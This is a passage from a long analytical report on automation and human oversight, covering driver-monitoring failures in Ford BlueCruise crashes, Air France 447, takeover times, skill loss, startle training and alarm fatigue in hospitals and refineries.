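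The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. That seems too strong. The San Antonio driver knew that BlueCruise required him to watch the road, which should have been enough. But he probably did not know about its 65 mph cut-off, which the manual omitted, and a driver who expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle has less reason to keep looking for one. Driving at the speed limit of 70 mph would still have put him above the cut-off.

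### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

The San Antonio crash is the clearer case of a driver failing to monitor automation. The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though it is unclear how recently. Someone in that condition might well have hit a stopped car even without automation.

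Speed was a separate factor. She was travelling 27 mph over the 45 mph limit, which cut the time she had to see the stopped car from 7.9 seconds to about 5. At 45 mph, the car's warning and braking systems would also have been more likely to work, and the cruise control's cut-off would not have applied. Ford offered a version of the cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise did not require it. Even with it on, a driver could have set the car to 65 mph in that work zone.

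The crash is therefore weak evidence about how hands-free driving affects a sober person, but much better evidence about the car's monitoring system, which classified this driver as attentive with high confidence for the five seconds before impact.

### What the car counted as attention

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, the car gives an alert, usually a message and a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts grow more urgent and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

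Even a 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks away for just under 5 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds therefore spends 96% of the time looking away without ever triggering an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car covers about 167 metres during each look away and less than 7 metres during each glance back.

The San Antonio driver did not go that far. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and in the last five seconds his eyes moved as follows:

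| Looking at | Duration | Distance to the stopped car at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

(The distances follow from the car's speed, which was nearly constant.)

The driver was looking away for four of the five seconds, and the monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout. Each look at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recommends to manufacturers designing in-car displays.

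The driver's first look at the road was the only one that could have prevented the crash, and it was probably too short. From behind, a stopped car looks much like a moving one, and at night the main clue is that its image grows. During the first look, as the distance fell from 120 to 107 metres, the image would have grown by about an eighth. During the second it would have grown by a third, but impact was then only 1.6 seconds away. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, cited by the NTSB, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a sudden hazard.

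The Philadelphia driver defeated the system in a different way. Two seconds before impact, the camera captured her facing forward and holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB later put a driver of similar height in the same position in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at a phone held above the wheel, upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. It correctly recorded that he was not looking at the windscreen when he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there.

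The camera sits below the phone and faces the driver, so the phone was almost entirely out of its view. It can measure only the direction of the eyes. A line from the eyes to a phone held at that height continues through the windscreen, and the software could not tell that the driver's gaze stopped at the phone. This test used one driver in a stationary car, so it shows that the system could make this mistake but does not establish that it did so in Philadelphia. A camera that follows only the eyes would also have difficulty detecting that a driver who is staring at the road is thinking about something else.

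### Counting glances, lockouts and hands on the wheel

One remedy is to add up the time a driver spends looking away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires this for its top ratings. It expects the car to warn a driver who looks away for three seconds continuously, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count.

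This is considerably better than Ford's rule, though less strict than it sounds. If looking at the road for two seconds resets the whole count, a driver could look away three times for just under three seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, then watch the road for two seconds and start again. That driver would look away nearly 80% of the time without getting a warning. The main benefit is probably the two-second look, which is long enough to notice that a car ahead is not moving.

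Repeating the San Antonio driver's pattern would have triggered this warning after about 12.5 seconds. It may not have helped him, because he had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each must have brought his eyes back to the road, but both times he returned to the screen. He was looking away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

A lockout is meant to deter this kind of driver by making the automation unavailable after a certain number of alerts, for example until the end of the trip. Ford's escalating alerts do not work this way, because a driver who looks up briefly each time never gets beyond the first stage. A lockout depends on accurate monitoring. It would not have affected a driver whose phone the camera mistook for the road, and false alerts would penalize drivers who were paying attention. It also returns the driving to someone who has just been distracted,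 so it needs to happen at a safe moment.

Many manufacturers have relied on a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which a sensor checks by detecting slight turns. This is cheap, but it doesn't show where drivers are looking. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver had used the automation for 37 minutes, and the sensor had detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. Drivers can also fool the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. The hands-free mode involved in both Ford crashes required hands on the wheel only to start. Requiring them throughout might have made it harder to hold a phone in the Philadelphia crash, but it would not have stopped the San Antonio driver from reading a map.

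Letting drivers use their hands to share the steering is more promising. In some systems, a small push on the wheel moves the car within its lane without switching the automation off, and the car holds the centre of the lane less precisely. Research that the NTSB cites found that this keeps drivers more engaged, perhaps because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. That perceptible imperfection may also make manufacturers reluctant to sell such systems.

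Test protocols determine which of these remedies reach the market. Euro NCAP now checks whether a car detects a phone in several positions, including high on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tests how well the camera tracks the eyes and head, whether the car notices a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and how easily a driver can get around the hands-on rule. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement, and in its 2026 report the NTSB called for one that covers accumulated glances away from the road and phones in the line of sight.

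Good test ratings are no guarantee. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but they disagreed about some other cars.

Giving the driver fewer failures to catch would also help. A US standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 requires automatic braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that braked as late as the standard allows at 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The risk of a serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. Such braking would probably help a driver like the one in San Antonio more than another chime would.

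### Attention and crash rates on real roads

Most studies of people driving their own or borrowed cars have found that attention falls when partial automation is on. The NTSB's review of these studies found that drivers use phones and in-car screens more than when driving manually, and that their average and longest looks away from the road both get longer. This could partly be good judgement, since people tend to turn the automation on when the road is easy.

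A 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of the same manufacturer's system and found that drivers were considerably more distracted with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. This is the closest thing to a field test of the idea that people watch less as automation improves, though the newer system may have differed in other ways too.

Warnings alone seem to have limited influence. In another study, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first warning to put their hands back every 3.2 miles on average. In an IIHS survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, the share comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the brand, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

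Drivers' reduced attention under partial automation has not clearly led to more crashes, but the technology has not clearly prevented crashes either. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking. After she adjusted for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, does reduce crashes.

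Cicchino's result has several possible explanations. Automated steering may prevent some crashes while distraction causes about as many others. Or it may have had little effect either way, because the study compared cars that had the feature, and their owners may have used it for only a small part of their driving. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the study does not cover hands-free systems with cameras, such as BlueCruise. It undermines any claim that partial automation has been shown to improve safety.

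Crash reports cannot yet fill the gap. US manufacturers must report serious crashes in which partial automation was on to the regulator, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called about it.

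## Taking back control at short notice

In a takeover, the automation returns control to a person, who must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Each step can fail separately. A driver may not hear a warning, may hear it but not see the lorry ahead, may see the lorry but brake when there is only room to steer, or may steer so sharply that the car spins.

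People under pressure do not always take these steps in order. In the best-known failed takeover, a pilot took the controls almost at once, but the crew never worked out what was happening to the aircraft.

### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had recently left for a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot and autothrottle switched off. The final report of the BEA (2012), the French air accident investigation agency, gives this sequence:

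| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and autothrottle disconnect; the aircraft starts to roll right | One co-pilot says he has the controls, and pulls the nose up as he corrects the roll |
| 2:10:16 | Nose rising towards 11 degrees | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | One speed reading recovers, at 223 knots | The other co-pilot has asked several times for a descent |
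| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed readings agree, at 185 knots | He keeps pulling as the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute | The captain has just returned |
| About 2:12:17 | The speed readings come back, and so does the stall warning | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down |
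| 2:14:28 | The recording ends | |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

Both co-pilots mentioned the first problem, the speed readings, within seconds. But neither ever referred to the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They may not have picked it out, because an altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began.

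Understanding what had happened was much harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit messages listed the consequences instead of the disagreement itself. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot flying later said he had the impression they "have speed".

The aircraft had also changed how it responded to the pilots. An A330 normally flies under software rules called normal law, which prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls on the stick. Without reliable speeds, the software switched to alternate law, which on this flight had no such protection and made the aircraft more sensitive in roll. The crew therefore lost the autopilot and stall protection at the same moment. The other co-pilot read out the change of law, but his colleague may not have taken in what it meant. If he still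 believed that the aircraft could not stall, he had a reason to disregard a stall warning.

The procedure for this failure involved setting a suitable nose angle and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise had produced none of the messages they now faced. The Air France pilots' first reactions were fairly typical. The BEA looked at other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

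The investigators attributed the force of the pilot's first pull on the stick to startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, and to a lack of practice at high altitude. They could not establish why he kept pulling. The flight director, which shows guidance bars on the pilot's main display, may have influenced him. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning they returned in vertical speed mode with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. Nobody called out the new mode. A pilot who followed the bars believing they would hold his altitude would have climbed.

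The stall warning then did the opposite of what the crew needed. When the deep stall brought the measured speed below 60 knots, the system treated its angle-of-attack data as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. There is no proof that this led him to believe lowering the nose was wrong, but the BEA concluded that the stops and starts made it harder for the captain to diagnose the stall.

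The original fault made the speed on the pilot's own display wrong for at most 61 seconds, and the engines and control surfaces worked throughout. Forty-four seconds after the disconnection, the nose was only about 6 degrees up and the wings were under control, so a firm descent would probably have saved the aircraft. Little more than a minute later, only an exceptionally determined crew might have saved it.

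The BEA concluded more broadly that manufacturers and regulators, when assessing failures, had assumed a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On this flight, the crew's failure to steady the aircraft made it nearly impossible to diagnose the fault and find the procedure. French courts have since tried Air France and Airbus over the accident.

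### How long drivers take

A car driver may have only a few seconds for all four steps. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected the largest set of measurements in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, most of them using simulators. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

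This spread understates the differences between drivers. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused 519 of these times, explains that each is the average for one experimental condition. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers varied more in the conditions where they were slower on average.

Slow drivers matter most for safety. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times and is commonly used for reaction times. About one takeover in 370 would then last more than ten seconds. That is too rare to show up reliably in an experiment with 40 people, but it would come to about 2,700 in every million takeovers on the road. The real tail could be longer, because few experiments include drivers who have fallen asleep.

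Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. The effect of urgency suggests that many drivers take longer because they have time. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers asked to resume control with no emergency took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

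More recent research has not produced a better single figure for takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, notes that many connected factors influence takeover time and that the studies are often hard to compare. On real roads, it can even be unclear when to start measuring. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers drivers of Level 2 cars, who often take over without any request from the car, so it measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's disengagement.

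### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel. That point is easy to record, but by the same measure the pilots of Air France 447 took over almost immediately, and they still lost control of the aircraft.

Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster, but their decisions were generally worse. Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that distraction barely delayed drivers in putting their hands back on the wheel but made their steering worse afterwards. Getting into position is almost a reflex, but a distracted driver still needs time to work out what the traffic is doing.

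Drivers take longer still to regain full control. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering was stable. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Drivers do not need perfectly steady steering to avoid a crash, so 35 seconds is too strict as a minimum. But after taking over, they drive worse than usual for much longer than the published takeover times.

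### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allow the driver to stop watching the road. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the driver must take over, the car issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. At 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in those ten seconds. The regulation generally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needs another 8 seconds and 139 metres to stop. The whole sequence therefore takes at least 18 seconds and covers about 470 metres.

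Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, and most drivers in the experiments would have had their hands on the wheel by then. But the slowest drivers took longer than that just to respond, and Merat's drivers took far longer to steer steadily. The figure is defensible mainly because the car keeps driving during the ten seconds and can stop by itself afterwards. If it switched off at the end instead, ten seconds would be dangerously short for some drivers.

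If a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the car to confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking the direction of the driver's gaze. This is a useful check on attention, but it cannot establish whether the driver has understood the traffic.

The ten seconds are not guaranteed. If the car or its automation has a severe failure, the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once. The car also has to recognise the problem early enough to issue the demand, and Tesla's system allegedly failed to recognise problems early.

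### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

No US rule requires Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to give drivers ten seconds' notice before they must take over. FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road, and sun glare, fog or dust can block their view. Since 2021 the cars have had software that is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

The US regulator opened an investigation of this software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the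 fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also refers to a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made that change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. Evidence about takeover requests suggests that removing the sound would make drivers slower to respond, although a chime that sounded at every patch of glare would soon lose its effect.

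NHTSA also asked Tesla for the delays at each stage, from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system disengages. These delays determine how long the driver has to take over. If a car will reach a hazard 8 seconds after its view starts to deteriorate, and it takes 5 seconds to detect the deterioration and 1 more to issue an alert, the driver has 2 seconds left, which is less than the average takeover time. A louder alert would not help much in this example, because most of the time has passed before the alert begins.

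These remain allegations. Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a crash rate, although NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla can also fairly argue that an attentive driver sees fog or glare without being told, but a driver who can still see the car ahead cannot tell that the system's cameras have lost it.

The investigation was still open in the autumn of 2026. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including how the alerts were designed and how long before each crash the last alert came (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* says the investigation covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million in the regulator's March document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*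 (2026), a timeline published in October, lists no outcome.

### Why more automation can make takeovers harder

The difficulty of a takeover depends partly on how much the automation was doing beforehand. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that ranked the automation in each by how much of the work it did. At the lowest level, the automation gathered or highlighted information. At higher levels, it interpreted the information, then recommended or chose an action, and at the highest level it carried the action out.

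With more automation, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse and knew less about the state of the system. The harm was most likely to appear where the automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do.

A plausible reason is that making decisions requires people to keep their understanding up to date. A pilot needs to know the aircraft's speed and height to choose each descent, but can approve the autopilot's choice without knowing them. When the automation fails, a pilot who has been making the choices can start from the third step of a takeover, while one who has only been approving them has to start from the first.

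More automation can still be safer overall if its routine benefits outweigh a worse response to rare failures. The result also rests on a few experiments, many of which used simplified laboratory tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Those operators had much more training than typical laboratory participants and worked in teams. The trade-off is therefore best treated as a risk to test for in each new system, especially one that will choose actions for people with little training.

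### Losing the skill to take over

Unlike the failures described so far, which happen within seconds or minutes, loss of skill develops over months or years. It leaves people less able to complete a takeover even when they notice the problem and have time to deal with it. Bainbridge predicted that manual control skills would decline, but the evidence suggests that some thinking skills may decline before manual skills do.

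Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they reported rarely practising these skills. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental work of flying by hand, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

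Pilots whose hand-flying skills are "mostly intact" may still fly less accurately when they lack recent practice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get very little practice, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying Air France 447 had spent 61 hours in the air but had made only two take-offs and one landing. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

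The two studies are reasonably compatible. Pilots who learned to fly by hand may become less precise without practice but still be able to do it, while they have no reason to keep up the habit of working out the aircraft's position when a map shows it. If so, a smooth manual landing is poor evidence that a pilot could cope with failed instruments.

Doctors may be losing skills too. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

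Before they began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure when they worked without it was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Other explanations are harder to exclude, because this was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed when the AI arrived, such as workload, could have affected the result. Counting those with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate in the examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before its introduction. That could mean the doctors' own contribution had weakened or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

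Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, especially as they still did almost half their examinations without help. They may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. That would be better news, since a habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study cannot distinguish between the two. A stronger study would introduce AI first at randomly chosen clinics and follow doctors at all the clinics for a year or more.

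### Training for startle and surprise

After Air France 447, aviation authorities called for pilots to train for the unexpected. Researchers distinguish startle, a brief physical reaction to something like a loud bang, from surprise, which occurs when events don't match what a person expects. Surprise lasts longer than startle, and automation causes it more often.

Surprise makes pilots worse even at something they have just practised. In a simulator experiment reported in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019), 20 pilots had refresher training on recovering from a loss of control. They then followed the procedure significantly less well when the event came without warning. All 20 levelled the wings before dealing with the angle of attack, which was the wrong order, even when they knew what was coming. The pilot of Air France 447 was also absorbed in controlling the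 roll at first.

Unpredictable training seems to help. In another of these experiments, ten pilots practised failures in a mixed order without knowing what would happen, while ten others practised the same failures in blocks and knew the details beforehand. All then faced a new combination of engine trouble and a weakened rudder. *Startled* (Ranaudo, 2019) reports that nine pilots in the first group landed successfully, compared with two in the second. Both groups reported the failures equally quickly, so the training helped with what pilots did after noticing them. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with so few pilots. However, the pilots rated their startle as only slight to moderate, and the test came soon after the training.

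A second kind of training gives pilots a routine for calming down. Landman tested a four-step checklist in which pilots relax, call out the basic flight readings, describe the problem and make a plan. The 12 pilots who had learned it planned ahead better than the 12 who had not. But their immediate responses were worse, because they tended to start the checklist too early.

One large European airline has taught a similar "reset" since 2017. Pilots announce it, press back into their seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax their muscles, and check on their colleague. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of the 217 who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 85 (39%) had used at least part of the method. Of the other 132, 56 gave unfamiliarity with it as a reason, in some cases because the event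 happened before the airline introduced it. Excluding those 56, just over half had used it.

Of the 85 pilots who used the method, 71 rated it moderately or very useful, mainly because it reduced stress. But the pilots expected it to be least useful in a group of situations that included automation surprises and loss of control. They thought it would be hardest to apply in a loss of control, and 10% thought it would be impossible then. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because people find the method hardest to use when they need it most.

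The survey is good evidence that pilots will use such a method, but weak evidence that it works. It measured opinions, the respondents were volunteers, instructors were over-represented, and two of the four authors worked for the airline. The first pull on the stick over the Atlantic took only seconds, so a reset would not have prevented it. A reset might have helped in the half-minute that followed, when the aircraft was still easy to save and both pilots were busy with separate problems. The airline's procedure rightly puts the flight path first and the reset second.

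### Practice without the automation

Regular practice is the obvious remedy for skills that fade through disuse. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and in hand flying without reliable airspeed readings, and many airlines encourage hand flying on ordinary flights.

What pilots practise matters as much as how often they practise. A calm approach flown by hand, with the map and guidance bars still on, exercises the skills that Casner's pilots had mostly kept. To practise the ones they had lost, pilots would need to switch off those aids too and work out their own position. An approach at low altitude also teaches little about handling an aircraft at 35,000 feet, where it has far less margin before a stall. Pilots should practise high-altitude handling in a simulator, because practising it on a passenger flight would endanger the people on board.

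The same approach could work in medicine, with doctors regularly examining patients without AI, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors already examined nearly half their patients without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If habit caused the fall, doctors may also need to compare their own results with and without AI, so that they notice when they have stopped searching.

### Gradual handover and safe states

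Automation can also hand over control in stages. A car could return the speed control first and keep steering until the driver is settled, or let the driver steer while it gently corrects mistakes. This avoids the all-or-nothing switch that Christoffersen and Woods criticised, and gives people time to regain their feel for the controls. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) examines warning times that vary with the driver.

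The disadvantage of gradual handover is that the person and the machine share control for a while. The crew of the John S. McCain lost track of who was steering during a transfer between two groups of people, and a driver could just as easily assume that the car was still braking. Gradual handover also needs automation that still works, so it suits a planned motorway exit much better than a sensor failure.

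Automation that can reach a safe state on its own goes further, because nobody has to respond in time. Regulation 157 requires this capability in Level 3 cars, and it is the strongest of the remedies for drivers because, unlike training, it works even when the driver is asleep. However, a car that stops in a motorway lane is an obstacle, and if its sensors have failed, it may be stopping with little information about what is around it.

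An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its safe state has to be a way of flying. Garmin's Autoland system, certified in 2020 for some small aircraft, can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. A much simpler system might have been enough on Air France 447. The procedure that the crew did not apply called for a set nose angle and thrust, and a computer can hold both without knowing the airspeed. If the automation had done this for about a minute, the speed readings would probably have returned before the pilots had to fly by hand.

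Designers cannot choose one safe state for every situation. In medicine, for example, an infusion pump that detects a fault can stop, which is sensible if it is delivering an antibiotic. But if it is delivering a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure, stopping could kill the patient within minutes, so a nurse has to take over at once.

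## Alarms that come too often or all at once

A nurse who must take over at once from a failing pump depends on an alarm to alert her. Alarms can be ineffective in two ways. A single alarm may be false so often that people stop responding to it. Or a hundred alarms, many of them true, may arrive in ten minutes, too many for anyone to sort in time. Making each alarm more accurate helps with the first problem but may do little for the second.

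### Why most alarms can be false

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low so that the system misses as few dangerous events as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, this makes false alarms common in safety work, because the system reacts to even slight deviations, most of which are harmless.

The chance that an alarm is true depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of checks on which a fault is present, known as the base rate. Let *d* be the share of faults that the alarm detects, and *f* the share of fault-free checks on which it sounds anyway. Bayes' rule then gives:

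P(fault | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of checks with no fault. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 checks with no fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are true.

| Detection (*d*) | False alarms (*f*) | Share of alarms that are true |
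|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 49.8% |

Perfect detection barely raises the share of alarms that are true, because the alarm was already catching nearly every fault. If the designer gets the extra detection by lowering the threshold, as in the third row, that share falls. Only a lower false alarm rate helps much, and for very rare events even that may not be enough. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculated that a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce 1,390 false alarms a year and 3.7 true ones.

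Ignoring such an alarm can be reasonable. If 9% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile only when it could prevent more than about 11 times the harm it causes. Responding may cause a lot of harm if it interrupts a nurse who is preparing another patient's drug. People respond more slowly and less often to alarms that are frequently false, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

But the alarm in this example is still informative, because the chance of a fault is 9% when it sounds, up from a base rate of 0.1%. Someone who ignores it every time will miss all 99 faults it detects. The best response is often to check another source, such as the patient or a second instrument, and designers can help by making that check quick and easy.

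### Alarms in hospitals

Intensive care is close to the worst case for these calculations. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at one US hospital for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

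An alarm can also be true but need no action, for instance when a patient's reading dips for a few seconds and recovers. Matthias Görges and colleagues (2009) observed staff in another intensive care unit. Staff ignored 41% of alarms, another 36% led to nothing useful, and 23% were effective.

Harm to patients is harder to count. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them involved a death. Hospitals report voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher. The reports also cover alarms that staff had switched off or set wrongly, so they do not show how many patients died because staff had grown used to false alarms.

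Sometimes the alarm itself is faulty. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 US recalls from 2001 to 2017, all in the class for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Fifteen involved alarm failures. In ten of these the alarm did not sound when it should have, and in five it was false. A false alarm can do direct harm because some pumps stop delivering the drug when it sounds. These recall counts do not give a failure rate per pump.

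### Milford Haven

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. This happened at Three Mile Island, but the case that most changed industrial practice was a later explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

An electrical storm that morning upset several of the refinery's units. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady them, while liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators at the controls received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

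The operators most needed to know that the outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Fewer alarms would not have corrected that reading, though they might have given the operators time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive alarms among several failings. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

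### Toledo

Twenty-eight years later, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the day almost minute by minute in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). Naphtha is a flammable liquid that refineries separate from crude oil.

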